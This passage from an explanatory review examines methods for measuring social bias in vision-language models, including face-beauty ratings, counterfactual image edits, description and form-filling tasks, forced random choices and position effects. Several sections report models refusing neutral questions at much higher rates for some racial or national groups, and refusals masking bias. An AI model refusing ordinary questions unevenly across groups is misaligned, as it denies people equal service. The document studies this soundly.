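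People rated the faces' beauty 3.02 on average, while GPT-5.3 averaged 4.41, Claude Sonnet 4 4.53, Gemini 2.5 Flash 4.69 and Grok 4.20 5.21. Grandas and colleagues conclude that chatbots systematically overrate beauty, which is true relative to these human raters. But an average face ought to score 4, the middle of the scale. The human average was almost a full point lower, and three of the four models came closer to 4.

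The order of the faces matters more for the halo effect, and agreement on the order was good. Grandas and colleagues compared each model with the human average using rank correlation, which is 1 when two judges put all the faces in the same order. The correlation was between 0.74 and 0.76 for three of the models and 0.58 for Grok. A typical human rater's correlation with the other raters was 0.59, but this comparison slightly favors the models because their ratings are averaged over at least six runs and a person's are not.

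A general upward shift has no effect on a counterfactual test, because a point added to every face's score cancels when a researcher subtracts one version's score from the other's. Differences between groups would not cancel, and here the models' ratings were more even across groups than the people's. The human raters scored men 0.65 points below women of similar age and ethnicity, while the models' gap was about 0.1 to 0.2. Relative to White faces, the models also rated Black faces 0.34 to 0.44 points higher than the people did. Grandas and colleagues caution that ethnic differences in these ratings may be specific to this collection of faces.

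Qoves, the company behind the study, sells personalised beauty advice, and all five authors work for it or its affiliates. In pilot runs some models refused to rate faces, so the team added an instruction to respond only with a number. Claude then refused 10 of its 612 requests, and the other models refused none.

### Swapping gender with an image generator

Researchers who study gender or race often generate their pictures, because a selfie filter cannot turn one group of workers into another. In *GenderBias-VL*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a person's gender changes the job that a model recognises in a picture. They used the image generator Stable Diffusion XL to create pictures of workers such as "a female chief executive", then instructed an editing model to "turn her into a male". Automatic checks removed pictures that did not contain exactly one person and pairs in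 which CLIP did not detect the intended genders. The final benchmark has 5,924 image pairs covering 177 occupations.

For each picture, the model chooses between the correct job and a similar one in which the other gender predominates in American statistics. Chief executive and executive secretary form one such pair. Open models reveal the probability of each answer, so Xiao and colleagues could measure shifts too small to change the answer itself. For a job, they take the probability of the correct answer for the male version minus that for the female version, and average this over the image pairs. If bias(M) is the result for the mostly male job and bias(F) the result for the mostly female one, the score for the two jobs is

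B = ½ [bias(M) − bias(F)]

In an invented example, a model recognises a male executive with probability 0.90 and a female one with probability 0.70, so bias(M) is 0.20. It recognises a male secretary with probability 0.60 and a female one with probability 0.80, so bias(F) is −0.20. B is then 0.20, and its positive sign means the model follows the stereotype.

Across 15 open models and three versions of the test, the average size of B was about 3 percentage points. Some job pairs scored far higher. One model reached 37 points for dentist and dental hygienist, and another reached 34 for chief executive and executive secretary. Most scores were positive.

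A model that barely uses the picture can also get a low score, so a low score does not show that a model is fair. The smaller version of LLaVA 1.5 scored only 1.85 points, but it chose the right job just 52 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Swapping the two options changed its accuracy by 96 points, so it was choosing by the position of the options rather than by the job. Xiao and colleagues therefore also report accuracy multiplied by (1 − |B|), which is high only when a model is both accurate and even-handed.

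The standard question in this benchmark also names the gender: "What is the male's occupation in this image?" To separate the word from the picture, Xiao and colleagues made one version that says "person" and another that keeps the gendered word but greys out the figure. The GenderBias-VL project page lists results for two commercial models on the ten job pairs with the strongest bias. The score here uses changes in the chosen answer, in per cent:

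| What reveals the gender | GPT-4o | Gemini-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Picture and word | 7.3 | 23.6 |
| Picture only | 6.7 | 13.1 |
| Word only | 11.2 | 30.3 |

The word alone affected both models' answers more than the picture alone did. But greying out the figure also hides evidence about the job, so the word can influence the answer more. Even so, much of what looks like visual bias in such a test may come from the wording of the question. The journal version by Xiao and colleagues, published in December 2025, extends the benchmark to 19 open models and again finds widespread gender bias.

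Other benchmarks use the same idea with different tasks. Xiao and colleagues describe PAIRS as a set of 40 images, showing ten working scenes in which the person's role is ambiguous, that was used to examine gender and racial bias in four models. They consider it too small for firm conclusions. Gulati and colleagues took 17 of their 19 gender-stereotyped job pairs from the paper that introduced PAIRS. SocialCounterfactuals is much larger, with 171,000 generated pairs of images and captions that vary combinations of features such as race and gender. It tests contrastive encoders by retrieval. Researchers later gave its images to text-generating models and compared how much toxic language and how many words about competence appeared in the replies.

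*VLBiasBench* (2024) tests 15 open and two closed models on 128,342 items, which pair questions with 46,848 images from Stable Diffusion XL. Some questions are open-ended and others offer a choice of answers. The images include attractive and unattractive people. Gulati and colleagues used retouched photographs instead because image generators can add their own stereotypes to the pictures.

### When the edit changes more than one feature

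The method's main weakness is that the two pictures in a counterfactual pair may differ in some other way that affects the model's judgment, which would invalidate the inference. Gulati and colleagues acknowledge that beauty filters also make people look younger. The filters may also make a photograph look more like a polished portrait from a company website, which could explain part of Gemma's rise from 10 to 54 per cent for "professional".

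The human ratings confirm that the filter made people look more attractive, and earlier work with the same pictures found no significant effect on how people perceived gender and race. But these findings don't show that attractiveness, rather than some other change, shifted the models' answers. The ratings do allow a closer check. The filter did not raise the attractiveness rating for about 18 of the 462 people, so if a model's answers shift just as much for them, retouching is the more likely cause. A shift that grows with the gain in rated attractiveness would strengthen the halo interpretation.

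An image generator may give male and female executives different offices or different ages, and an edited picture keeps the setting of the original. Xiao and colleagues reduce this problem by editing pictures of women into men and pictures of men into women. They also use CLIP to check gender, keeping only the people it classifies clearly as male or female. Many of the tested models process images with CLIP or a similar encoder, so the benchmark may favour pictures in which these models can detect gender especially easily.

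*Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025) took four widely used collections of real photographs, in which objects and backgrounds often go together with gender, and altered only things other than gender. Masking an object, blurring the background or shifting the colours was enough to distort the measured gender bias. Tests that use real photographs therefore need to control the rest of the scene to isolate the effect of gender.

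### Real photographs with edited faces

One compromise is to edit only the face in a real photograph. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, did this with 48 pictures of people in six occupations. They used one of Google's image models to make ten versions of each picture, one for each combination of five racial groups and two genders, and kept the clothes, pose and background the same. The intended race and gender were both recognisable in 97.9 per cent of the edited pictures. Their multiple-choice findings were similar with a different editing program, and their main findings held when they checked for altered expressions and for faces that no longer matched the body. They still limit their conclusions to this editing method because an edit may also change a person's apparent age.

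To measure how much the control matters, Chen and colleagues also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to estimate salaries from both their edited pictures and the ordinary photographs that Huang and colleagues had used in *VisBias*. For each group they calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far the answers about that group differ from the answers about everyone, with 0 meaning no difference. For Middle Eastern people it was 25.8 with the ordinary photographs and 2.1 with the edited ones. For men it fell from 11.7 to 4.7. The two sets of pictures also differ in other ways, so control may not explain the whole drop. The results for education were mixed, and the figure for Black people rose from 2.5 to 4.9, so uncontrolled photographs can hide a difference as well as exaggerate one.

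Differences between groups remained after all this, including in newer models. When made to choose which of two versions of a person earned more, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3-VL tended to pick the man. They often picked White men and seldom picked Black women. The average split between two groups was about 93 to 7 for Gemini and about 92 to 8 for GPT-5. When asked whom the user would feel more comfortable approaching, the models favoured women, and the splits were much less extreme.

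These splits are probably a little too wide, because Chen and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders and kept it only if the model picked the same version twice. They discarded 19 per cent of comparisons. Most of these were refusals, but in the rest the model's choice changed with the order, which is evidence that it had no preference. However, their margins of error account for the small number of source photographs, which simple tests on repeated trials do not.

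The same benchmark partly tests whether a face still matters when the model has other information. In 24,000 prompts, each model received an occupation, a short biography and one of the portraits, and had to recommend a salary. Changing only the face still shifted the recommendation. Racial gaps were largest for chief executives, where some models recommended much lower salaries for people who were not White. In other occupations, these gaps could shrink or reverse. Gender gaps were usually smaller. The mean and the median sometimes led to different conclusions, because a few very high salaries can raise the mean.

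GPT-5's judgments about education changed with the form of the question. When it had to choose between two versions of a person, it tended to pick the man as more educated. When it saw one picture at a time and chose from four levels of education, it rated the women higher. Imperfect editing cannot explain this reversal, because both tasks used the same pictures.

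## What do descriptions and form-filling reveal that direct questions do not?

GPT-5's reversal on education came from two versions of a direct question. In *VisBias*, Huang and colleagues gave the same models both direct and indirect tests. The models they tested are now outdated, so the results mainly show how the methods work and where they can mislead.

### Four tasks for the same models

Huang and colleagues collected 700 photographs through Google Images, ten for every combination of two genders, five racial groups and seven occupations (basketball player, nurse, firefighter, chief executive, cook, doctor and lawyer). They then set four tasks.

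1. **Multiple choice.** The model picks the person's income bracket, education, political leaning and religion from a list.
2. **Yes–no comparison.** The model sees two people with the same occupation and answers whether one earns more, or has more education, than the other.
3. **Description.** The model describes each photograph in detail 16 times, which gives 11,200 descriptions per model.
4. **Form.** The model receives a personal information form with 20 attributes, five of them already filled in at random, and completes the rest.

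The first two tasks are direct tests and the last two are indirect. The model receives the form as an image, but the form contains no photograph, so the form-filling task tests associations between written attributes rather than reactions to a face.

| Model | Multiple choice | Yes–no, income (%) | Yes–no, education (%) | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | refused 99.7% | 2.9 | 2.9 | completed |
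| GPT-4o | refused 100% | 0 | 0 | completed |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | refused 98.8% | 7.1 | 1.4 | completed |
| Llama 3.2 | answered | 11.4 | 1.4 | refused 94.3% |
| LLaVA 1.6 | answered | 0 | 21.4 | failed on 57.3% |

For the yes–no figures, Huang and colleagues asked the model two questions about each of 70 pairs, first whether person A is more educated than person B and then whether A is less educated. A model that rates one person as more educated should answer "yes" to one question and "no" to the other. Answering "no" to both expresses no judgment, so the test has a neutral option. The table gives the share of pairs on which the two answers differed, but it doesn't show which group the model favoured. A model that considered an older-looking doctor better educated than a younger one would raise its score even if both doctors were White men.

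In the multiple-choice task, LLaVA gave men higher incomes than women and assigned religions by ethnicity. Llama's answers about religion also varied far more by race than by gender. Neither model could answer "none", because the only options were Islam, Christianity, Hinduism and Buddhism.

GPT-4V, GPT-4o and Gemini refused the multiple-choice questions but completed the indirect tasks, which fits the usual account of alignment training. Llama did the opposite, guessing the religion of strangers but refusing to complete most of the forms, so indirect tasks do not always avoid refusals. Huang and colleagues conclude that the forms bring out stronger biases than the direct questions. The tasks share no unit of measurement, so this conclusion rests on their judgment of the kind of association they found, not on a measured difference.

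### Words that set one group apart

Huang and colleagues compared the descriptions using the "marked words" method, which Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) introduced for text models in *Marked Personas*. The method finds words that occur significantly more often in texts about one group than in texts about a baseline group.

Suppose "blazer" appears 60 times in 100,000 words about women and 20 times in 100,000 words about men. The method first adds some occurrences to both counts, depending on how common the word is in the other texts, so that rare words don't produce extreme ratios. If it adds ten to each, the odds ratio is about 70/30, or 2.33. The natural logarithm of that ratio is 0.85, and its standard error is √(1/70 + 1/30), or 0.22. Dividing the logarithm by its standard error gives a z-score of 3.9, which is above the cut-off of 1.96, so "blazer" is a marked word for women. A word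 with three occurrences for women and one for men has the same raw ratio but would fall far short of the cut-off.

The baseline is the "unmarked" group, the one that speakers treat as the default and seldom name. Cheng and colleagues use White people and men, because American texts usually leave a White person's race unmentioned. The results of *VisBias* partly support this choice. The word "asian" is among the top marked words for Asian people in four of six models, while "white" is on none of the lists for White people. (The sixth model was Midjourney, an image generator that can also describe pictures.)

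The choice of baseline matters more with five racial groups than with two genders, where it only decides which list gets the label "marked". The method compares each of the other four racial groups with White people but never with one another, so it cannot show how descriptions of Black and Asian people differ. It also misses words that a model leaves out for one group. If a model called everyone except Asian people "confident", that word would not appear on the Asian list.

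A marked word may reflect what is visible in a photograph rather than a bias. "Hijab", for example, is a marked word for women and for Middle Eastern people in all six models, and a hijab can be seen. "Modesty" and "muslim", which some models used for Middle Eastern people, are inferences about the person. The clearest sign of a stereotype is "doctor", a marked word for men in Gemini's and LLaVA's descriptions, although the photographs show equal numbers of male and female doctors. The pictures may still have contributed, because the women might more often have worn scrubs and the men white coats.

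Other marked words clearly come from individual photographs. The lists for Asian people include "statue", "gavel" and "dessert", and Gemini's list for White people includes "nowitzki", the surname of a basketball player. Because each photograph has 16 descriptions, a single statue of Lady Justice in a lawyer's office can add 16 or more occurrences of "statue". The z-score counts these as separate evidence, which is the same problem of repeated trials. Counting the photographs behind each word would be a simple correction.

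Huang and colleagues also counted words from a published list of stereotypes. In Gemini's descriptions of Black people, 12.9 of every 1,000 words were on the list for Black people, compared with 8.3 for GPT-4o. But they counted each group's words only in descriptions of that group. According to Cheng and colleagues, the list for Black people includes "tall" and "athletic", and a seventh of the photographs show basketball players. To tell a stereotype from an accurate description, one would need to count the same words in descriptions of White players.

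Measuring whether the words are positive or negative does not solve the problem. GPT-4V described women slightly more positively than men, while GPT-4o described them slightly less positively. Positive words can also carry a stereotype. Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's portraits of Black women emphasised "strength" and "resilience", which a sentiment score counts as positive. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), a later text-only study that also used marked words, found that such stereotyped descriptions became less common when the prompt used a person's name or took the form of an interview.

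### When one entry in a form changes another

The forms need a different score, because the researchers want to know whether one entry, such as "Asian" under race, changes what the model writes under another heading, such as religion. Huang and colleagues compare two distributions. P is the share of each religion across all forms, and Q is its share across the forms that say "Asian". The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far apart they are:

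D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [ P(x) / Q(x) ]

The sum runs over all the religions, and the result is zero if the two distributions are identical. Here is an example with invented numbers, in which 20 forms say "Asian":

| Religion | P, all forms | "Asian" forms | Q, share of "Asian" forms | P ln(P/Q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christianity | 0.50 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.458 |
| Islam | 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.139 |
| Hinduism | 0.15 | 4 | 0.20 | −0.043 |
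| Buddhism | 0.15 | 10 | 0.50 | −0.181 |

The divergence is 0.37. Most of it comes from Christianity, whose share fell, while Buddhism, whose share more than tripled, lowers the total. The score therefore shows that the distribution changed, but a researcher has to look at the shares as well to see which religion the model favoured.

Suppose the two Muslims in the "Asian" forms had been Buddhists. Q would then be zero for Islam, so the formula would divide by zero and the divergence would be infinite. The usual remedy is smoothing, or adding a small number to every count. Adding 1 to each of the four "Asian" counts gives a divergence of 0.51, and adding 0.01 gives 1.41. Huang and colleagues treated a divergence of 1 or more as a strong association, so the choice of smoothing would determine whether this example qualified. Their published algorithm has no smoothing step. Zeros are hard to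 avoid in their data because each model completed 400 forms, an average of 25 for each of the 16 occupations on the form. They excluded entries that occurred in only one form, but two or three forms can easily agree by chance.

This procedure produced 370 strong associations, many of them harmless, such as that a person under 18 is single and a student. Huang and colleagues therefore had three people rate each association on a five-point scale, and counted it as biased if the average was 3 or higher. The biased associations included inferring that an athlete is Christian and that a heterosexual person has the personality type INTJ, one of the 16 types in a popular personality test. GPT-4V, GPT-4o and Gemini also tended to link certain ethnic groups with specific religions, such as Asian people with Buddhism.

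The raters judged whether one may infer an individual's second attribute from the first. A model completing a form has to write something, and the most common religion in a country is a sensible entry for an invented athlete. Some of these associations could therefore match the real population, while others exaggerate it. Buddhists are a minority in Asia and among Asian Americans, so a model that regularly describes Asian people as Buddhist overstates a real difference. Comparing the model's shares with survey figures would show which associations are exaggerated, although an accurate share can still be a stereotype when a user applies it to one person.

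### Searching without a list

Huang and colleagues chose the attributes on the form in advance, and most bias tests likewise start from known stereotypes. In *BiasDora*, Raj, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) searched more widely, using about 400 descriptions of people, such as "pierced person" or "blind person", across nine categories, including age, disability, nationality and income. Image generators drew each kind of person, and GPT-4o and LLaVA described the pictures.

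Raj and colleagues used a score called tf-idf to find distinctive words. It multiplies how often a word appears with one kind of person by a weight that shrinks as the word appears with more kinds. "Rebellious" would score high if it appeared mostly for people with piercings, unlike "smiling," which might appear for nearly everyone. The researchers used a significance test, corrected for the large number of words, to remove associations that chance could explain.

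*BiasDora* found associations that standard tests seldom include, such as between blind people and despair, students and being broke, and alcoholics and being widowed. LLaVA's descriptions contained more negative associations than GPT-4o's. The most offensive results in the study, including comparisons of people with animals, came from text-only word completion.

Part of each association may come from the image generator. If it drew blind people with sad faces, a model that wrote "despair" would be describing the picture. To remove this effect, Raj and colleagues collected a second, strictly factual description of each picture and subtracted its words from the results. But they had told the model to leave interpretation out of the factual description, so it might omit "despair" even when the face looked desperate, and the word could then remain in the results. They also acknowledge that "black"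 may refer to clothes. In one of the four versions of the task, they asked outright for stereotypes linked to the image, and a correct answer there shows only that the model has learned the stereotype.

### What a refusal can hide

*VisBias* scores refusals as unbiased, which can make a model's bias rate look low. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 questions about people's jobs and gives the stereotyped answer to nine of the other ten. Its bias rate is 9 per cent under this rule but 90 per cent among the questions it answers. The first figure describes what users see, and the second gives some indication of how the model might answer if it refused less often. When Huang and colleagues disguised the multiple-choice questions, GPT-4V and Gemini answered them, and both showed a tendency to credit men with more education that their refusals had concealed.

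Refusals can also be a form of unequal treatment. Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *VISTA*, asked six vision-language models the same neutral questions about generated pictures of people from five racial groups. Four models answered nearly everything. Qwen2-VL refused 51 per cent of questions about Asian people and 35 per cent about Black people, and Phi-3.5-Vision refused 65 per cent about Asian people and 49 per cent about Middle Eastern people. The gaps persisted with real photographs. Each group had only ten pictures, so the exact rates could change with another set. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports uneven refusals in text-only tests. Among religious groups, the rates were highest for Jews and Muslims.

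Treating refusals as ordinary replies can hide this inequality. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) tested three text models on prompts about Americans and North Koreans with mental health conditions, such as prompts about renting them a room. One model, Llama 3.1, refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. Other models then served as judges and flagged biased replies. Without the refusals, one judge flagged replies about North Koreans 2.38 times as often as replies about Americans. With the refusals included, the ratio fell to 2.03 because the judge considered most refusals unbiased, so the gap looked smaller even though Llama had refused more prompts about North Koreans.

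One word list registered the refusals, but only because it contained "can", which the program found in "I can't". Kashif and colleagues recommend separately reporting how often the model refuses for each group and how biased its answers are when it does answer. They also suggest a separate category for replies that begin with a disclaimer and then answer.

### Stories and descriptions from newer models

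Refusals have made many older direct tests hard to use. In *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026) drew 300 prompts from each of four benchmarks. GPT-5 refused 49 to 97 per cent of the prompts, depending on the benchmark, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 81 to 100 per cent. Hirota and colleagues counted "unsure" as a refusal, although it can be the right answer to a question about a stranger's job.

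Hirota and colleagues instead presented the photograph as a picture of the user. Their prompt included a photo of "me" and a request for a short story about an imaginary person, including that person's job, education and personality. None of the models they checked refused. They then used another model to extract the character's attributes and compared these across the users' genders and races.

They used the total variation distance, which avoids the problem with zeros. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. In the religion example it is 0.40, and changing the two Muslims to Buddhists raises it only to 0.50. For the stories, Hirota and colleagues measure how far each job's split between groups is from an equal split, on a scale from 0 to 100. If 30 of 40 stories about mechanics were for male users, that job would score 50.

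All 20 models scored above zero. For gender, GPT-5 scored 14.5, GPT-4o 26.3 and the highest-scoring open model 48.0. GPT-4o's stories featured software developers more often when the user was a man. But a job that appears in only one story belongs entirely to one group and scores 100, so even a model with no preference would score above zero. If it invented many unusual jobs, it would score higher. Randomly shuffling the users' gender labels and recalculating the score would show how much of GPT-5's 14.5 is due to chance.

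Hirota and colleagues regard giving the character the user's gender as personalisation, and they leave gender out of the score. But the character's gender may still affect the job the model gives it. For example, the model may give a female user a female character, then make that character a nurse because it associates women with nursing. That is a stereotype about characters in stories, and it doesn't show that the model has judged what the user could do.

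The method depends less on the background of the photograph than the descriptions in *VisBias* do. When Hirota and colleagues switched from close-up faces to everyday scenes, the vocabulary changed much more in one model's descriptions than in its stories. Datta and colleagues faced a similar problem with character sketches written from pictures. When an image model had altered pictures of men to make them look gay, the sketches often mentioned fashion stylists and jewellery designers, but the image model may also have added stylish clothes.

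Panda, Yadav and Malviya (2026), in *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models*, kept the picture the same and changed only the prompt. They asked 15 models to describe a person in a generated image, then asked again, adding that the person may have a disability. A judging model compared the two descriptions and flagged new claims that nothing visible supported, for example that someone at a desk seemed withdrawn. It found such claims in 37 per cent of cases for Grok 4, 39 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 41 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o's rate was 3 per cent, but the model withheld some or all of the description in 42 per cent of cases.

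The models were prompted to take the disability into account, so some of the added material may result from that instruction. A control prompt with an irrelevant detail, such as the person's birthday, would show how much a model embellishes when given any new information. The judge also received only the text, so it could not check claims against the picture.

A model's result on one indirect task poorly predicts its result on another. Besides the stories, Hirota and colleagues had the models explain technical terms and answer exam questions for users whose photographs were attached. Across models, the correlations between bias scores on the three tasks ranged from −0.11 to 0.21. A model whose stories show little bias may still give women simpler explanations of physics. None of these tasks involves a decision about a real person.

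## Which option does a model pick when none is better?

A forced choice between two people reveals a preference only if a model with no preference would pick each about half the time. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can spread their choices evenly when the options are equivalent. Its benchmark, RandomBench, has 100 text questions and 100 questions with pictures. Most tell the model to choose at random among things such as drawers, dots or identical slips of paper. Zheng and colleagues asked each question 50 times and interpreted any departure from an even spread as an implicit bias.

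The researchers allowed only a final answer, with no written reasoning, and set the temperature to 1. Temperature controls how random a model's replies are. At 1, the program draws each token with the probability the model assigns it, so if 90 per cent of replies give the same answer, the model itself strongly favours that answer.

### The three indices

Let K be the number of options and P(k) the share of the 50 picks that went to option k. RandomBench uses a Randomness Index (RI), a Bias Intensity Index (BII) and a Bias Consistency Index (BCI):

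RI = −Σ P(k) ln P(k) / ln K

BII = Σ P(k) ln [ P(k) / (1/K) ]

BCI = max P(k) − 1/K

RI is the entropy of the model's picks, which measures how evenly they are spread, divided by ln K, the largest value that entropy can take. RI is 1 for a perfectly even spread and 0 for a model that always picks the same option. BII is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's picks and an even spread. BCI is the favourite option's share of picks minus the share it would have in an even spread.

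Suppose a model picks one of four options in 97 per cent of trials and each of the others in 1 per cent. The entropy of its choices is 0.168, and the maximum for four options is ln 4, or 1.386. RI is the first figure divided by the second, or 0.12. BII is the second minus the first, or 1.22. BCI is the top option's share minus the share it would have if all four were picked equally often, which is 0.97 − 0.25, or 0.72.

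For any set of shares, BII equals ln K minus the entropy, or ln K × (1 − RI). RI and BII therefore carry the same information when the number of options is fixed, and a low RI with a high BII is one finding reported twice. BCI can carry different information. For example, shares of 50, 50, 0 and 0 per cent give the same BCI as shares of 50, 17, 17 and 17 per cent, but the RI is 0.50 for the first set and 0.90 for the second. None of the indices shows which option the model favoured.

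Chance alone has only a small effect on these scores. A model choosing at random among four options 50 times would average an RI of about 0.98 and a BCI of about 0.07.

### Seven models in two languages

The average RI of every model was far below 0.98:

| Model | Pictures, English | Pictures, Chinese | Text, English | Text, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
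| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.07 | 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Average | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.41 |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that pictures make models less random. In English, all seven models were less random with pictures than with text, but in Chinese the average gap disappears, and Claude, Doubao and Kimi were more random with pictures. The benchmark also uses different questions for text and pictures, so even the English gap may come from the questions. A stronger test would present the same options once in words and once in pictures.

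Changing the language of the instruction often changed which option a model favoured. GPT-5.1 answered "heads" in 84 per cent of English coin tosses and 54 per cent of Chinese ones. In one picture question, Claude chose the triangle every time in English and a different shape in French, so its choice did not reflect a fixed preference for something in the picture.

Zheng and colleagues also replaced the labels A to D with shapes, Greek letters or random codes. Models still picked some options more often than others, but their favourites changed. In one question with Greek letters, Claude chose γ in 86 per cent of trials and Grok in 72 per cent. Zheng and colleagues suggest that models favour γ because it is common in scientific writing. But γ had replaced C, which most models also favoured when all four options were blank, so a preference for the third option in a list would explain both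 results.

### A blurred rose and a random PIN

The same problem affects a striking result from the benchmark. Zheng and colleagues showed models a row of four roses that were identical except for a slight blur on the edge of one, which a casual viewer would not notice. Claude picked the blurred rose in 44 of 50 English trials and all 50 Chinese ones. Seven models were tested in both languages, and the blurred rose was the most frequent choice in ten of the 14 combinations of model and language.

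The blurred rose was always third from the left. In three of the other four cases the favourite was the second rose, so a general preference for the middle of a row explains the results about as well as sensitivity to blur. Moving the blur to each of the four positions or showing a row of four sharp roses would distinguish between the two explanations.

Another question asked for a random four-digit PIN, which gives 10,000 options. Zheng and colleagues report an RI above 0.87 for most models and 0.99 for Qwen. Their formula cannot produce these values, because the highest possible RI for 50 picks, reached when all 50 are different, is ln 50 / ln 10,000, or 0.42. The appendix gives K as 10,000 and mentions no special normalisation. Dividing by ln 50 instead, or scoring each digit separately, could give the reported values.

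Fifty different PINs would also be weak evidence of randomness. A model that drew only from 1,000 favourite PINs would produce about one repeated pair in 50 draws. The result therefore doesn't support the claim that having many options partly fixes the problem.

Zheng and colleagues also report that more capable models, as ranked by users' votes on the Arena leaderboard, choose less randomly. With seven models, a correlation must exceed about 0.75 to pass the usual significance test. The models also differ in maker and training, and their order by RI depends on the language. For pictures, Claude had the lowest RI in English but the third-highest in Chinese.

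### Why an uneven random pick is not an attitude

Text models show the same tendency with numbers. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that one model, asked for a random number from 1 to 100, answered 42 in 78 per cent of calls. When the instruction ruled out 42, the model answered 37 in 52 per cent of calls, so the tendency to concentrate on one number was not specific to 42.

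People have favourite numbers too. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, cites surveys in which 28.4 per cent of 1,770 people chose 7 when asked for a number from 0 to 9. But as with the judgments of faces, this figure pools many people's answers, so it can't be compared directly with one model's repeated answers.

RandomBench includes some pictures of people, and models chose firefighters, elderly people and young girls more often than chance. This could reflect a social bias, but the same models also strongly favour some blank options, so a tester would need to show that the models still favour the same people when the pictures change places.

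### Separating the place from the letter

In most tests with several pictures, each option has both a position and a label. If the man is always on the left and labelled A, a model that tends to pick option A, the left picture or the first picture will appear to favour men. The same thing can happen with any trait, question or group.

Kim, Baek and Lee (2026), in *Seeing Like a Shopper*, measured these effects separately using pictures of shop shelves. Each shelf unit held 12 products of one kind, such as soft drinks, with a letter on each. They moved the products so that each one occupied every place once, and they assigned the letters in reading order, in reverse or at random. The model had to put one product in its basket. Kim and colleagues then fitted the choices with this formula:

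P(j) = exp(α_j + γ_j + δ_j) / Σ exp(α_i + γ_i + δ_i)

P(j) is the probability of choosing option j, α is the effect of its letter, γ of its place and δ of the product itself. The sum runs over all 12 options. Converted to odds, the results for three current commercial models were:

| | Letter A, compared with an average letter | Top shelf, compared with bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash | × 2.3 | × 1.9 |
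| Claude Haiku 5.5 | × 3.5 | × 3.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | × 8.8 | × 2.0 |
| People | – | × 1.1 |

With two equally good options, a factor of 2.3 would turn an even split into 70 to 30. GPT-6 Luna's estimate for the top shelf is uncertain, and its true factor could be close to 1. The human figure comes from an experiment with 348 shoppers in which the top shelf's advantage was not statistically significant.

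When Kim and colleagues turned the pictures upside down, Qwen and Claude favoured the bottom shelf, which was now at the top of the image. Their preference therefore depended mainly on where a shelf appeared in the image. The effect of the letter was largely specific to A, since M gained much less when the labels ran from M to X.

Position still affects a model's choice without letter labels. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), a Qwen model chose among pictures labelled with meaningless codes. It picked the first picture in 51.8 per cent of calls, compared with the 27.8 per cent that an even spread would have given.

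These effects weaken when the question has a clear answer. Asked for "something to check whether you have a fever", the three models in the shelf test chose correctly on 90 to 96 per cent of shelves, wherever the thermometer was. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) reports a similar pattern for text. When changing the order of the options changed a model's answer, at least one of the two answers was nearly always among the options the model already ranked highest. Place and label therefore matter most in tests like those with two similar strangers, where the options are close and the question has no right answer.

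### What counterbalancing cures

Presenting each pair in both orders stops a preference for a place from passing as a preference for a person. But it can also make a real preference look weaker. Let d be a model's preference for person A over person B, in log-odds, and b its preference for whichever picture comes first. The probabilities of choosing A when A comes first and second are

p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^−(d + b)) and p₂ = 1 / (1 + e^−(d − b))

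This closely resembles Thurstone's law, with a slightly different curve. In an invented example, d is 0.5, and the model either has no preference for the first picture (b = 0) or a strong one (b = 3):

| | b = 0 | b = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses A when A is first | 62% | 97% |
| Chooses A when A is second | 62% | 8% |
| Average of both orders | 62% | 52% |
| Pairs with the same winner in both orders | 53% | 10% |
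| A's share of those pairs | 73% | 73% |

The preference for A is the same in both columns, but the average falls from 62 to 52 per cent when the model strongly prefers the first picture. A tester could easily mistake 52 per cent for neutrality.

Keeping only the pairs in which the model picks the same person twice, as Chen and colleagues did, has the opposite effect. It raises A's share to 73 per cent, because requiring two wins in a row removes a larger share of B's wins than of A's. It may also discard most of the data. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), one model that compared edited images reversed 60.9 per cent of its verdicts when the order changed, but only 10.5 per cent when the same question was repeated. The problem was less severe in Chen and colleagues' face comparisons. Their check found that the model chose the first picture in 51.1 per cent of calls and that about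 90 per cent of its choices stayed the same when the pictures were swapped.

A better remedy is to average the log-odds. In the example, the average of 3.5 and −2.5 is 0.5, the true preference. *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) similarly uses the sum of the two log-odds to rank generated images. The method needs the model's token probabilities or many repeated answers, and it is exact only if being first helps both people equally.

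Averaging cannot recover a preference from a model that always gives the same letter. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) compare such a model to a student who marks the first answer without reading the question. If the examiner swaps the answers on half the exams, the student's choices appear perfectly balanced. They gave nine text models 18 dilemmas about values, and on all 18, DeepSeek-V4-Flash mostly gave the same letter in both orders.

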